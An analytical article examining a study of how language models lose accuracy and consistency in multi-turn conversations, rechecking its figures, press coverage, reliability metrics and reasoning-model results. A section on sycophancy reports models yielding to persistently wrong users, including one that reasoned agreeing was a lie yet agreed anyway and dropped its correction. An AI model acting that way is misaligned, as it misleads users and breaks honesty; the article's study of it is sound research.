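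o3's full score of 81.6 looks oddly low. These are elementary word problems, and Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller open model, scored 84.2 on the same complete problems in the tests by Chen and colleagues. A mismatch between o3's way of writing answers and the scoring could be one reason, though nothing in the scores confirms it. If o3's true full score was higher, its retained share of 77% on this task is too flattering.

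#### Captions and summaries

Gemini did best on table captions by a wide margin, scoring 46.2 in conversation, or 84% of its full score of 54.8. GPT-4.1 had almost the same full score, 54.6, but scored only 28.6 in conversation. R1 had the lowest scores in both settings, with a full score of 27.0 and 20.0 in conversation.

On summaries, o3, Gemini and Claude all scored above 23 in conversation and kept about 80% or more of their full scores. R1 kept 66% and GPT-4.1 kept 50%. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini lost more than half of their summary scores, so GPT-4.1 may share a weakness with the company's earlier models that o3 does not have.

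GPT-4.1's position changes so much between rankings because of its results on these two tasks. It was the strongest of the six overall on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, but it lost about half its score on the other two. Its average of 61.8% doesn't reflect its performance on either kind of task very well.

### The 39% and "from 90% to 65%"

The 39% drop reported in headlines is the average for all 15 models, which kept an average of 61.0% of their scores. Each drop is a percentage of the model's own starting score, so a model that began at 90 and fell by 39% would end at about 55.

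The six models compared here did slightly better than the full group, with an average drop of 36%. The largest drops came from less capable models, such as OLMo 2 13B at 49.5% and Claude 3 Haiku at 47.6%. Laban and colleagues write that the stronger models get "equally lost", which is only roughly right, since the five models with the highest mean full scores kept 62% of those scores on average, compared with 57% for the five with the lowest.

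The paper's introduction gives another widely repeated pair of figures, an average performance of 90% with complete instructions and 65% in conversation. These figures do not match the paper's own results table. The scores there average about 66.5 in the full setting and 39.6 in the sharded setting, counting only five tasks for the two models that could not do summaries. The highest averages among the 15 models were 78.1 in the full setting, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 49.0 in the sharded setting, from GPT-4.1.

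The two pairs also give different drops. Falling from 90 to 65 is a loss of 28%, while falling from 66.5 to 39.6 is a loss of 40%, close to the headline figure of 39%. The one-point difference arises because the 39% averages the percentage drops for each task and model, while the 40% compares two overall averages.

The introduction does not explain where 90 and 65 come from. The 90 fairly describes strong models on tasks with right-or-wrong answers, where the six models averaged 91.9 with complete instructions. But they averaged only 54.5 on those tasks in conversation, well below 65. The math averages are much closer to the introduction's figures, at 90.1 with complete instructions and 67.1 in conversation.

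The 90% and 65% figures could also be left over from an earlier calculation, though this is only a guess. In the preprint, Laban and colleagues give the drop as 39% in the abstract but 35% in the caption of the opening figure. A 35% drop would leave 65% of the original score, which someone could have mistaken for the score itself. The conference version changed the caption to 39% but kept the sentence about 90% and 65%.

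Averaged over all six tasks, GPT-4.1 fell from 76.2 to 49.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 78.1 to 47.3. Windows Central added to the confusion by applying the fall from 90% to 65% to "models like GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro". Those figures roughly match Gemini's math scores, which fell from 90.2 to 64.3, but its results on database queries and actions were far worse.

The Decoder instead reported a fall from about 90% to 51%, alongside the correct average drop of 39%. Subtracting 39 from 90 gives 51, so The Decoder probably treated a 39% drop as a drop of 39 percentage points. Microsoft's page for the study gives only the 39% figure, which the results table supports.

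## The gap between a model's best and worst runs

A model that averages 60 might solve the same 60% of problems every time or have about a 60% chance on each one, and the average doesn't show which. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times partly to tell these cases apart. They concluded that a model's best results get only slightly worse in conversation, while the gap between its best and worst results more than doubles. The gap is real, but their method tends to count a drop in accuracy as a loss of consistency.

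### Three measures

Ten runs of one instruction give ten scores between 0 and 100, here written S₁ to S₁₀. The study summarizes them in three numbers:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S₁₀) ÷ 10
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the ten scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Suppose a model summarizes the same documents ten times and scores 12, 14, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 26, 28 and 30. Its average performance is 21. Its aptitude, the 90th percentile score, is about 28. Its unreliability is the gap between the 90th percentile (a good run) and the 10th (a bad run), which is about 14. Lower unreliability is better. Laban and colleagues also define reliability as 100 minus unreliability.

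All three numbers are averages of values calculated separately for each instruction. A model therefore gets no penalty for doing consistently well on easy problems and consistently badly on hard ones.

### Three ways to fall from 90 to 60

In an appendix, Laban and colleagues use an imaginary test of ten instructions, each run ten times, to show why an average score is not enough. The model averages 90 with complete instructions and 60 in conversation, but several sets of scores could average 60.

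| Case | Results over ten runs | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 9 instructions always right, 1 never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Conversation, lost aptitude | 6 always right, 4 never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Conversation, lost reliability | 6 right in seven runs, 3 right in six runs, 1 never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Conversation, some of both | 3 always right, 5 right in six runs, 2 never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

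The appendix lists U as 60 in the last row, but the researchers' formula gives 50, because five of the ten instructions had mixed results.

Trying again has a good chance of working if the model has lost reliability, but it is pointless if the model has lost aptitude, because the same four problems will fail every time. According to the paper, the real results look most like the last row, with a small loss of aptitude and a large loss of reliability.

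### Results for the six models

The table gives each model's result in the full setting, then in the sharded setting. The figures are averages over all the tasks, taken from a chart by Laban and colleagues. Because of rounding, U can differ by a point from the gap between the other two columns.

| Model | Aptitude (90th percentile) | 10th percentile | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82 → 71 | 68 → 24 | 14 → 47 |
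| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 → 71 | 70 → 20 | 13 → 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80 → 66 | 60 → 18 | 21 → 48 |
| o3 | 79 → 68 | 58 → 18 | 21 → 50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78 → 65 | 63 → 14 | 15 → 51 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74 → 65 | 61 → 17 | 13 → 48 |

The six models' good runs were somewhat worse in conversation than with complete instructions, and their bad runs were much worse. On average, their aptitude fell by 12 points, from 79 to 68, while their 10th-percentile score fell by 45 points, from 63 to about 18. A bad run by GPT-4.1 scored 68 with complete instructions and 24 in conversation.

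Rewording the instructions had little to do with this. The models' average unreliability was 16 in the full setting, 19 in the concatenated setting and 49 in conversation. Their average aptitude was 79 in both single-message settings.

The differences in reliability between the models almost disappeared in conversation. With complete instructions, unreliability (U) ranged from 13 for Gemini and Scout to 21 for Claude and o3. In conversation, all six models scored between 47 and 51. The chart has no margins of error, but with about 100 instructions per task, each value is probably uncertain by around 3 points. The 8-point range with complete instructions is large enough to be meaningful, but the 4-point range in conversation is too small to show that GPT-4.1, which had the lowest U, is the most consistent.

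Laban and colleagues observe that in the single-message settings, more capable models also tend to be more reliable. Gemini and GPT-4.1 fit this pattern, with the highest aptitude of all 15 models and very low unreliability. Scout is an exception. It had the lowest aptitude of the six but was as consistent as Gemini when given complete instructions. Microsoft's Phi-4 was unusually unreliable for its aptitude, with an aptitude of 81 and an unreliability of 39, although it did not attempt the summary task.

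The researchers also set a standard for developers. A reliable model should have about the same aptitude in conversation as with a single message, and its unreliability in conversation should be below 15. It should achieve both without lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects its wording. No model came close, as the lowest unreliability in conversation was 44, from Cohere's Command A. GPT-4.1 had the lowest among the six, at 47.

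The paper does not explain the choice of 15, but it is a realistic level for a single message. GPT-4.1, Gemini, Scout and Llama 3.3 70B were all below it in the full setting, and R1 was right at it. To meet the standard, a model would therefore have to be about as consistent in conversation as the best models already were with complete instructions.

### The 15% and 112% figures

Press reports on the study often said that aptitude fell 15% and unreliability rose 112%. Both figures compare averages over all 15 models. Aptitude fell from 76.2 to 64.5, and unreliability rose from 23.5 to 49.9. The main text of the paper gives the fall in aptitude as 16%.

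Windows Central's headline wrongly says "reliability tanks by 112%", though the article correctly says that unreliability rose by 112%, as The Decoder had reported the year before. Reliability fell by 35%, from 76.5 to 50.1, and a score on a scale from 0 to 100 cannot fall by more than 100%.

The correct figure is an average for all 15 models. Unreliability rose more steeply in the six named in the article, tripling on average from 16 to 49, and their reliability fell by 39%. The increase was smaller across all 15 because some of the weaker models were already inconsistent when given complete instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's unreliability, for example, rose only from 49 to 56.

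Laban and colleagues call the fall in aptitude "non-significant". In statistics, this would mean the fall could easily be due to chance, but aptitude fell for all 15 models, by between 6 and 17 points. The researchers probably mean that the fall is small compared with the change in reliability. A loss of 12 points in a model's better runs would still matter to most users.

### What unreliability means when answers are right or wrong

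Percentiles work well for summaries, which can score anywhere from 0 to 100, but less well for the four tasks where every run scores either 0 or 100.

To find a percentile of the scores from ten runs of the problem about Jay's snowballs, a program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the value a set fraction of the way along the list. By default, NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, places the 90th percentile one-tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth, and the 10th percentile nine-tenths of the way from the lowest score to the second lowest.

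If the model gets the problem right two to eight times, the two highest scores are both 100 and the two lowest are both 0. The 90th percentile is then 100, the 10th percentile is 0, and U is 100. If it is right nine times, only the lowest score is 0, so the 10th percentile is 90 and U is 10.

| Correct runs out of ten | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
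| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Laban and colleagues do not say which percentile method they used. Other common methods give different results for one or nine correct runs, but they all give 100 for two to eight.

On these four tasks, U is roughly the percentage of instructions that the model got right in two to eight of the ten runs. Aptitude is roughly the percentage that it got right at least twice, which is a generous definition. If a model used to solve Jay's problem every time and now solves it twice in ten tries, its average performance on the problem has fallen by 80 points, but its aptitude is still 100, so the whole loss counts as unreliability.

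#### Why harder tasks look less reliable

Unreliability also depends on how hard the task is. The next table shows the scores a hypothetical model would get on average from ten runs if it had the same chance of success on every instruction and each run were independent of the others.

| Chance of success in each run | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 100 | 12 |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 30 |
| 60% | 60 | 100 | 96 |
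| 30% | 30 | 86 | 86 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 30 |

If this model's chance of success falls from 90% to 60%, its unreliability more than triples and its aptitude does not change, even though the only difference is that it gets fewer answers right. If its chance of success falls from 30% to 10%, its unreliability goes down because it now fails almost every time.

In conversation, OLMo 2 13B kept only about half of its performance, the smallest share of the 15 models in the study, but its unreliability rose only from 47 to 48. Its aptitude fell from 67 to 50, and its 10th percentile fell from 20 to 2. It already had mixed results on many instructions when they were complete, so in conversation it failed some of those every time, while other instructions became mixed. GPT-4.1 and Gemini started near the top of the scale on most tasks, where even a modest loss of accuracy produces many mixed results.

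The same effect helps explain why the models look so alike in conversation. U changes little across the middle of the scale, from 86 at a 30% chance of success to 96 at 60%. The six models averaged between 51 and 63 on the right-or-wrong tasks in conversation, a range where U can't distinguish well between models that differ somewhat in accuracy.

#### Is the loss mainly one of reliability?

The claim that models mainly lose reliability partly results from these definitions. If aptitude required success in half the runs instead of two out of ten, more of the drop would count as lost aptitude. Laban and colleagues note that other percentiles are possible but report results for only one pair.

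The claim could have been false, though. If conversation had made some instructions impossible and left the others unaffected, accuracy would have fallen without any rise in unreliability, as in the "lost aptitude" case of the imaginary test. The large rise in U rules this out as the main explanation, since the models still succeeded at least occasionally on most of the instructions they could handle before.

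The right-or-wrong instructions also can't all have been equally hard in conversation, because nearly all of them would then have had mixed results. The six models' unreliability averaged 49 across all six tasks. Even if captions and summaries had contributed nothing to that average, at most about 74% of the right-or-wrong instructions could have had mixed results, so at least a quarter must have gone almost always right or almost always wrong.

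Some of the variation between runs in conversation comes from the simulated user, which can word the shards differently and reveal them in a different order each time. With complete instructions, all ten runs start from exactly the same text. The user seems to account for the smaller part of the variation. In a small test that kept the user's wording as consistent as possible, GPT-4o's unreliability in conversation fell only from 41.0 to 35.8, still about twice the 17.8 it had with complete instructions.

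The scoring rule has the opposite effect on aptitude. Because it keeps the best of several attempts, a model is more likely to succeed in at least two of ten runs. If each conversation had allowed only one attempt, aptitude would probably have fallen by more than 15%.

Using the 10th percentile avoids much of the argument over labels. On right-or-wrong tasks, it is roughly the percentage of instructions that a model gets right at least nine times in ten, which is close to what most people mean by "reliable". It fell from 63 to about 18 across all six tasks, so the models could handle far fewer instructions reliably, whether from lower ability or more variation.

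#### A test on other questions

*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) applied the same measures to questions that require several facts. It tested ten models, none among the six compared here, and ran each question five times. In most tests, a search system fetched documents for the model before each reply. Scores depended on how many words an answer shared with the correct one, so partial credit was possible.

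When the search used everything the user had said so far, average scores fell by 11.7% in conversation, compared with 17% when the models had no search system. With the search system, unreliability rose 47%, from 13.4 to 19.7, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points. This is the same pattern Laban's team found, on a smaller scale. It is not fully independent support, because the correct answer is often a name or a date, which tends to score either 0 or 100 even when partial credit is available.

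Gemma-4-31B's average score fell by only 0.7 points in conversation, but its unreliability nearly doubled. Such a small drop can't explain that increase, so conversation can make a model less consistent even when it hardly affects the average.

### Splitting the same instructions into one to eight pieces

In the main experiment, each turn reveals one small fact, but real requests vary in how much they leave out. Earlier research on public chat logs, cited by Laban and colleagues, found that slightly incomplete requests were about as common as severely incomplete ones. To test whether shard size mattered, Laban's team ran a smaller experiment that changed only the number of shards each problem was split into.

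The researchers selected 31 instructions that had eight shards each. GPT-4o then merged the shards to make versions with two to seven shards, keeping the wording as close to the original as possible. For the one-shard version, the researchers put all the information in a single list, as in the concatenated setting. This made 248 instructions, and they ran each one ten times with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

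The 31 instructions probably came from code and math alone, although an appendix also lists captions as a source. The caption instructions have only five shards each, and GPT-4o's aptitude of 100 on the one-shard versions would be almost impossible if captions were included.

| Shards | GPT-4o: A | GPT-4o: 10th percentile | GPT-4o: U | GPT-4o-mini: A | GPT-4o-mini: 10th percentile | GPT-4o-mini: U |
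|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 19 | 90 | 58 | 32 |
| 2 | 87 | 38 | 49 | 68 | 23 | 45 |
| 3 | 91 | 45 | 46 | 77 | 13 | 65 |
| 4 | 91 | 26 | 65 | 74 | 16 | 58 |
| 5 | 94 | 29 | 65 | 65 | 13 | 53 |
| 6 | 87 | 26 | 62 | 68 | 10 | 59 |
| 7 | 90 | 23 | 68 | 65 | 10 | 56 |
| 8 | 90 | 19 | 71 | 69 | 13 | 56 |

The biggest change came between one shard and two. GPT-4o's 10th percentile fell by more than half, from 81 to 38, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 58 to 23. After that, GPT-4o's aptitude stayed between 87 and 94, with no clear trend. GPT-4o-mini's scores changed little beyond three shards.

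Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of pieces, or shards, makes no major difference to reliability, and that only giving all the information at once improves it much. This fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o, whose unreliability rose again after three shards, from 46 to 65, and reached 71 with eight. GPT-4o's 10th percentile fell from 38 with two shards to 19 with eight. With only 31 instructions, each value could be off by about 15 points, so it is unclear how much of the later decline is real. The results show a large effect at two shards, but not that further splitting is harmless.

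The conference version, unlike the preprint, cautions that this test used only instructions with eight shards, which are more complex than the study's typical instruction, with three to five. Even the two-shard versions were therefore fairly difficult, which may explain why scores fell so sharply at two shards and did not keep falling at the same rate. Laban and colleagues expect that a wider range of instructions would show a more gradual decline, but such a test would mix the effect of splitting with the effect of complexity.

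Two messages were enough to cause most of the damage, even though every version contained the same total information. Like the translation test, this suggests that the main cause is an incomplete first request rather than the length of the conversation, although GPT-4o's results are consistent with some extra harm from each further message. The experiment stopped at eight shards and included none of the six models, so it doesn't show what happens to them in a chat of dozens of messages.

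## Whether the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek R1 avoided the drop

o3 and DeepSeek R1 did not avoid the drop. On average, they retained 62.5% of their scores in conversation, while the other 13 models retained 60.8%. This 1.7-point difference is small compared with the range among those 13, from 50.5% to 66.1%. The two reasoning models were also no more consistent in conversation.

o3 and R1 lost points on different tasks. In conversation, R1 scored 70.9 on code and o3 scored 53.0, but o3 did better on actions (60.2 to 47.5) and summaries (26.5 to 17.2). Their scores on the other three tasks were within five points of each other.

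Laban and colleagues conclude that extra computing time for reasoning does not, on its own, let a model plan its way through a conversation. Reasoning could be expected to help at two points in a conversation like the one about Jay's snowballs. Early on, the model could detect that Jay's speed is missing, and ask for it or wait. At the end, when it has every fact, it could discard its earlier answer of three hours and redo the calculation. Both o3 and R1 could use the facts when given them all at once, since they did about as well with the bulleted list as with the original instructions.

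### Longer replies as an explanation

Laban and colleagues suggest reply length as a possible cause. The reasoning models' replies were on average 33% longer than the other models', and longer replies tend to contain more assumptions. If a model invents a rate for Jay before the user gives one, that rate stays in the conversation, and the model may later treat it as something the user said.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect. When one model ran the same instruction several times, the conversations with longer replies usually scored somewhat lower, except on actions, where the conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest. Because this compares each model with itself, it does not show that a model with longer replies than its rivals will do worse than they do, as the explanation requires. The analysis also pools all 15 models, so the link may not hold for o3 and R1 in particular.

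Laban and colleagues also do not say whether the 33% includes the reasoning itself, and they give no separate figures for o3 and R1. OpenAI does not show developers o3's full reasoning, so a guess by o3 would normally become part of the conversation only if it appeared in the visible reply.

If the only effect of reasoning were longer replies, o3 and R1 should have lost more than the other models, but they lost about the same. Reply length can therefore explain their drop only if reasoning also helped in some other way that roughly offset the extra assumptions. That is possible, but the study did not test it, for example by making o3 keep its replies short.

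Short replies can also hurt performance. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models the same travel problems, such as finding the last train that arrives before sunset, both in isolation and at the end of a conversation with a booking assistant. The models did consistently worse in the conversation, and the researchers attribute most of the gap to its multiple turns. They also tested a version that limited replies to two sentences, where they expected lower scores. A model that reasons in its visible reply has little room to calculate in two sentences.

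### What a test of two models can show

The results for o3 and R1 show that reasoning does not reliably prevent the drop. They do not measure how much reasoning helped or hurt, because the researchers did not test either model without reasoning.

The study did not include DeepSeek V3, which would have been a natural comparison for R1 because it was DeepSeek's non-reasoning model of the time and was built on the same base model. R1 retained 60.8% of its score, which would mean that reasoning helped a good deal if V3 would have retained 50%, but that it did harm if V3 would have retained 70%. Comparing R1 with GPT-4.1 or Llama 4 Scout cannot show whether reasoning helped, because those models also differ from R1 in size, training data and much else.

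The simulated user gave at most one fact per turn, so a model also gained little from noticing several gaps at once. Reasoning could still have helped it hold back a wrong answer or start over at the end.

Models can do well in these conversations without built-in reasoning. Chen and colleagues trained five small non-reasoning models to wait for missing facts, among other things. In math conversations, the trained models scored 92% to 100% as high as the original models had when given all the facts in one message.

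### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet

The paper's classification of only two of its 15 models as reasoning models is doubtful. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as a model that reasons before it replies, and developers cannot turn the reasoning off. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also in the study, reasons by default. Laban and colleagues set the temperature and maximum reply length but left the other settings at their defaults, so both Gemini models almost certainly reasoned during the tests.

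Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an optional reasoning mode, extended thinking, which stays off unless a developer requests it. The mode needs a budget of at least 1,024 tokens, and the researchers limited Claude's replies to 1,000, so Claude must have run without it. The paper's label therefore fits how the researchers used the model.

Counting the two Gemini models as reasoning models changes the averages only a little, with the four reasoning models retaining 63.8% of their scores and the other 11 retaining 60.0%. Much of that gap exists because the 11 include the weakest models in the study. Among the six models compared here, o3, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro retained slightly less on average (63.1%) than GPT-4.1, Claude and Scout (64.6%). Reasoning doesn't appear to have given much protection in either grouping.

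The limit on reply length may have lowered Gemini's scores. Laban and colleagues allowed o3 and R1 up to 10,000 tokens per reply, to leave room for reasoning, but allowed every other model only 1,000. Google's API counts a model's reasoning toward the limit, so if the 1,000-token limit applied to Gemini as described, its reasoning and answer together had to fit in about 750 words. A reply cut off at the limit would be incomplete or empty and would usually score 0.

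Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot have reached the limit often with complete instructions, because it had the highest average of all 15 models there. The researchers also report that replies seldom reached the limit. Cut-off replies are harder to rule out in conversation, where an incomplete request can make a reasoning model write much more than usual, so some of Gemini's drop might come from the limit. But Claude, which used no extended thinking, fell about as far as Gemini on the actions task, so a large drop on that task can occur without the limit causing it.

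Running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and with enough tokens for both, would also have provided the missing comparison of the same weights with and without reasoning.

### A newer reasoning model on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues repeated the four right-or-wrong tasks with three models, including DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, a successor to R1. They ran each instruction five times and put the shards in a fixed, logical order instead of letting the simulated user choose. The table shows scores in the full setting, then the sharded setting.

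| Model | Code | Database | Actions | Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.2 → 51.4 | 92.5 → 52.5 | 93.7 → 45.5 | 87.2 → 64.9 | 86.9 → 53.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.2 → 39.4 | 96.3 → 49.4 | 90.2 → 35.6 | 94.5 → 69.6 | 91.1 → 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 98.3 → 78.4 | 94.4 → 43.6 | 92.2 → 42.3 | 94.0 → 78.8 | 94.7 → 60.8 |

Liu and colleagues print 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average in the full setting, but its four scores average 91.1.

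The DeepSeek model's average fell by 36%, compared with 38% for GPT-4o-mini and 47% for GPT-5.2. It kept about 80% or more of its score on code and math, but less than half on database queries and actions. It averaged 60.8 in conversation, higher than R1's 54.3 on the same four tasks in the original study. Some of that difference may come from the changed method, since GPT-4o-mini also scored about three points higher here than in the original study.

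Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is ineffective when a request is ambiguous. This conclusion, like their broader argument, fits the early turns better than the last one, where a model could benefit from working through the problem again. The DeepSeek model's results on code and math are consistent with that possibility but don't establish it, because Liu and colleagues did not test the model with its reasoning switched off. Comparing it with GPT-5.2 is a poor substitute for that test because OpenAI offers GPT-5.2 with several levels of reasoning, although Liu and colleagues call it a standard model.

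### The same model with reasoning on and off

Two benchmarks from 2026 make this comparison on other kinds of conversation. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026) tested two models with and without reasoning on seven sets of multi-turn tests, covering abilities such as memory, math and safety. Reasoning slightly raised both models' overall averages. But both did worse on Multi-IF, which tests whether a model follows instructions over several turns in different languages, and the Qwen model's score fell from 67.21 to 51.46.

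The researchers describe this as a trade-off between complex reasoning and control over the output. A simpler cause, the token limit, could also have contributed. The researchers allowed 4,096 tokens per turn in reasoning mode, and if Qwen's reasoning sometimes used most of them, some replies would have been incomplete.

*Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) compares 11 model families on six aspects of conversation, and five of the families have versions with reasoning on and off. Reasoning generally brought larger gains on tests of memory, carrying out tasks and locating information. It made almost no difference on "action suppression", which seems the closest of the six to holding back an answer until the necessary information is available. Kimi K2.5 improved overall with reasoning but got worse at combining information.

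These results suggest that reasoning probably helps in conversation, but more with some things than others. They cannot be used to estimate how much reasoning would change the 39% drop, because neither benchmark gives a model the same task both as one complete message and in shards.

### Do reasoning models ask for what is missing?

A paper published before the main study cast doubt on the hope that a reasoning model would notice missing information and ask about it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) tested models on questions that lacked a fact needed for the answer. Ideally, a model would quickly point this out or ask for the fact. The reasoning models often answered anyway, and their replies were much longer than both their own replies to complete questions and the replies of non-reasoning models.

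*Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) found a similar pattern in math problems. Reasoning models produced much longer reasoning when they failed to ask for a missing fact than when they asked for it. In about 20% of these failures, the model recognized in its reasoning that it needed to ask but gave an answer anyway.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 and several other reasoning models. Each problem lacked one or more facts, usually no more than four. The model could request one fact per turn and had to decide when it knew enough to answer. This setup lets researchers score the model's questions separately from its answer.

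On logic problems, the models mistook an incomplete problem for a complete one only 0.6% of the time. They were much worse at judging how many facts were missing. When a problem lacked two facts, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high. No model picked out the exact facts needed for such a problem more than 40% of the time, and telling the models the right number helped only modestly. They often stopped asking questions too soon. They answered the logic problems correctly when the researchers supplied all the missing facts, so their difficulty was in gathering information rather than in logic.

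Huang and colleagues also found that when a model's visible reasoning before its first question mentioned more of the relevant facts, the model was more likely to collect everything it needed later. Remarking that the problem was incomplete had almost no link with success. In Jay's problem, this suggests that a general thought such as "I may need more information" would help little unless the reasoning also mentions melting.

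A poor first question did little harm in these tests. For 12 of the 14 models, conversations that started with an irrelevant question and then a relevant one ended with enough information nearly as often (within five percentage points) as those that started well. Models may recover more easily from a wrong question than from a wrong answer because the question adds no false solution to the conversation.

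The comparison with o3 and R1 has limits. Huang and colleagues told the models that they could ask for facts, but Laban's team gave no such hint in most tasks. Laban's team also did not compare the reasoning models with versions that had reasoning switched off.

Newer models differ in whether they tend to ask for too much clarification or too little. *LHAW* (2026) studies AI agents on long tasks whose instructions are missing details, and uses another language model to classify the agents' questions. Among trials in which the agent asked something, GPT-5.2 asked for unnecessary clarification in 38%, while Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all the models, the share with too little clarification was 26%, compared with 48% among trials that failed. This does not prove that asking too little caused the failures, since harder tasks may produce both.

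### When the reasoning is right but the reply is wrong

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, is another multi-turn failure, and it shows more closely how a model's reasoning can differ from its reply. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for it with a simulated user who is persistently wrong and argues for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 opening questions assume a false fact, and the other half rest on a stereotype. A model counts as having given in when it states the false claim as generally true.

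In one conversation about the belief that traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that sensors in the road detect metal, and it kept to this explanation for 11 turns. On the twelfth, it agreed with the user. In its reasoning for that turn, it called agreeing a lie and planned to add a correction, but it left the correction out of its reply.

The models often gave in while their reasoning still contained the correct position. Tang and colleagues could read the reasoning of four models, and used another model to check for this. On the questions with false facts, the correct position was still there in 83% of the cases where Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each gave in, 65% for the small open model Olmo3-7b-Think and 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. On the questions with stereotypes, the figures ranged from 65% to 89%.

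Tang and colleagues take this to mean that the models chose to please the user and had not lost the correct answer. The data do not establish that the models chose to please the user, because written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model produces its reply, and a correct fact can appear there without being the conclusion. The results do show that a model can include the right answer in its reasoning and still give a wrong one in its reply.

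SPINE also includes a near match for the missing comparison. Olmo3-7b comes in an ordinary "Instruct" version and a reasoning version, "Think", which are the same size but had different later training. With false facts, Instruct gave in on 90 of 100 questions and Think on 88, though each figure includes 37 questions on which the model did not state the correct position even in its first reply. With stereotypes, Instruct gave in on 44 of 100 and Think on 62, a gap that is probably too large to be chance. Reasoning did not protect this model and may have made it easier to sway, although the different training could also be responsible.

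Other studies suggest that the reasoning itself can go wrong under pressure. In *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), models agreed with false medical claims in 6.99% of multi-turn trials, in which they had already answered and were then challenged. This was nearly three times the rate in single-turn trials. In the multi-turn trials, the models' reasoning more often turned to their own earlier answers, and when it did, they were much more likely to give in. The study found an association, so doubt about an answer may have led the models both to return to it and to give in.

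*Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) describes a more direct test, with models that read images as well as text. When these models gave in to pressure, they usually did so in both their reasoning and their answer. The researchers then replaced the reasoning a model had produced under pressure with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure, and let it write only the final answer. On visual math problems, this corrected 79.2% of the answers where the models had given in. It worked much less well on questions about medical images, where the models' errors came more from misreading the image or deferring to the user. Correct reasoning can therefore correct an answer when the task depends on a long calculation, at least in the three models tested.

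None of these experiments directly explains the results for o3 and R1. The simulated user in the o3 and R1 conversations never argued and gave only true facts, so the models had no false claims to resist.

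## What the models did when they lost track of the task

The simulated user never gave false information, so any that appeared in these conversations came from the models' replies. Laban and colleagues illustrate this with a math conversation in which Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the study, has to count the calories in some pastries.

The user first asks for the total calorie count of Andrew's pastries without saying what he baked, so the model invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant with 250 calories and a raspberry mille-feuille with 320. The user then says that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls. These should have replaced the invented pastries, but the model adds them to the list as "Type E" and guesses 85 calories for each. When the user mentions 300 mini blueberry muffins, the model adds them as "Type F" and guesses 120 calories for each.

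Next, the user explains that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one. The model applies this ratio to the pastries it made up, cutting the mille-feuille to 107 calories. In the fifth turn, the user gives 600 calories for a normal cinnamon roll, and the model correctly works out 40,000 for the 200 mini ones. In the sixth and last turn, the user gives 450 calories for a normal muffin, and the model correctly works out 45,000 for the muffins. It then gives 45,000 as its answer, but the correct total is 85,000, the sum of the last two results.

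Laban and colleagues argue that the early assumptions made the problem needlessly complicated, until the model lost track of the user's request for a total. The model still used the label "Type F" from its invented list in the final reply, but the 45,000 includes none of the invented calories. Its last mistake was to answer only the latest message, which it might have done without inventing anything. One conversation isn't enough to show whether the early assumptions caused that mistake, so the researchers also looked for patterns across all their conversations and described four behaviors as possible causes of the drop.

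### Answering too early

A model that answers before it has all the facts has to guess the rest. To see whether this did harm, the researchers sorted conversations into five groups by how far into the conversation the model first tried to answer. They could do this only for code and math, the two tasks where the timing varied enough.

| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
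|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.9 | 52.7 | 60.6 | 69.0 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 45.7 | 53.5 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.2 | 35.6 | 55.3 | 68.0 | 71.6 |
| o3 | 21.0 | 37.9 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.5 | 43.1 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 50.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 39.8 | 36.8 | 51.0 | 57.9 | 64.8 |
| Average of all 15 models | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |

Conversations in which the model waited until the last fifth to answer scored 64.4 on average, more than twice as high as those in which it answered in the first fifth. All 15 models scored higher in the last fifth than in the first, but some scored lower in the last fifth than in the fourth. R1 fell from 66.4 to 50.2, OLMo 2 13B from 47.3 to 26.4, and Gemini from 64.6 to 63.8. Laban and colleagues are therefore not quite right that later attempts went with higher scores for "every single model". R1's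 decline may mean little, because the paper doesn't say how many conversations each score is based on.

The pattern is strong, but it doesn't show that answering early caused the low scores. The groups contain different problems, and the ones a model answers early may be harder to begin with.

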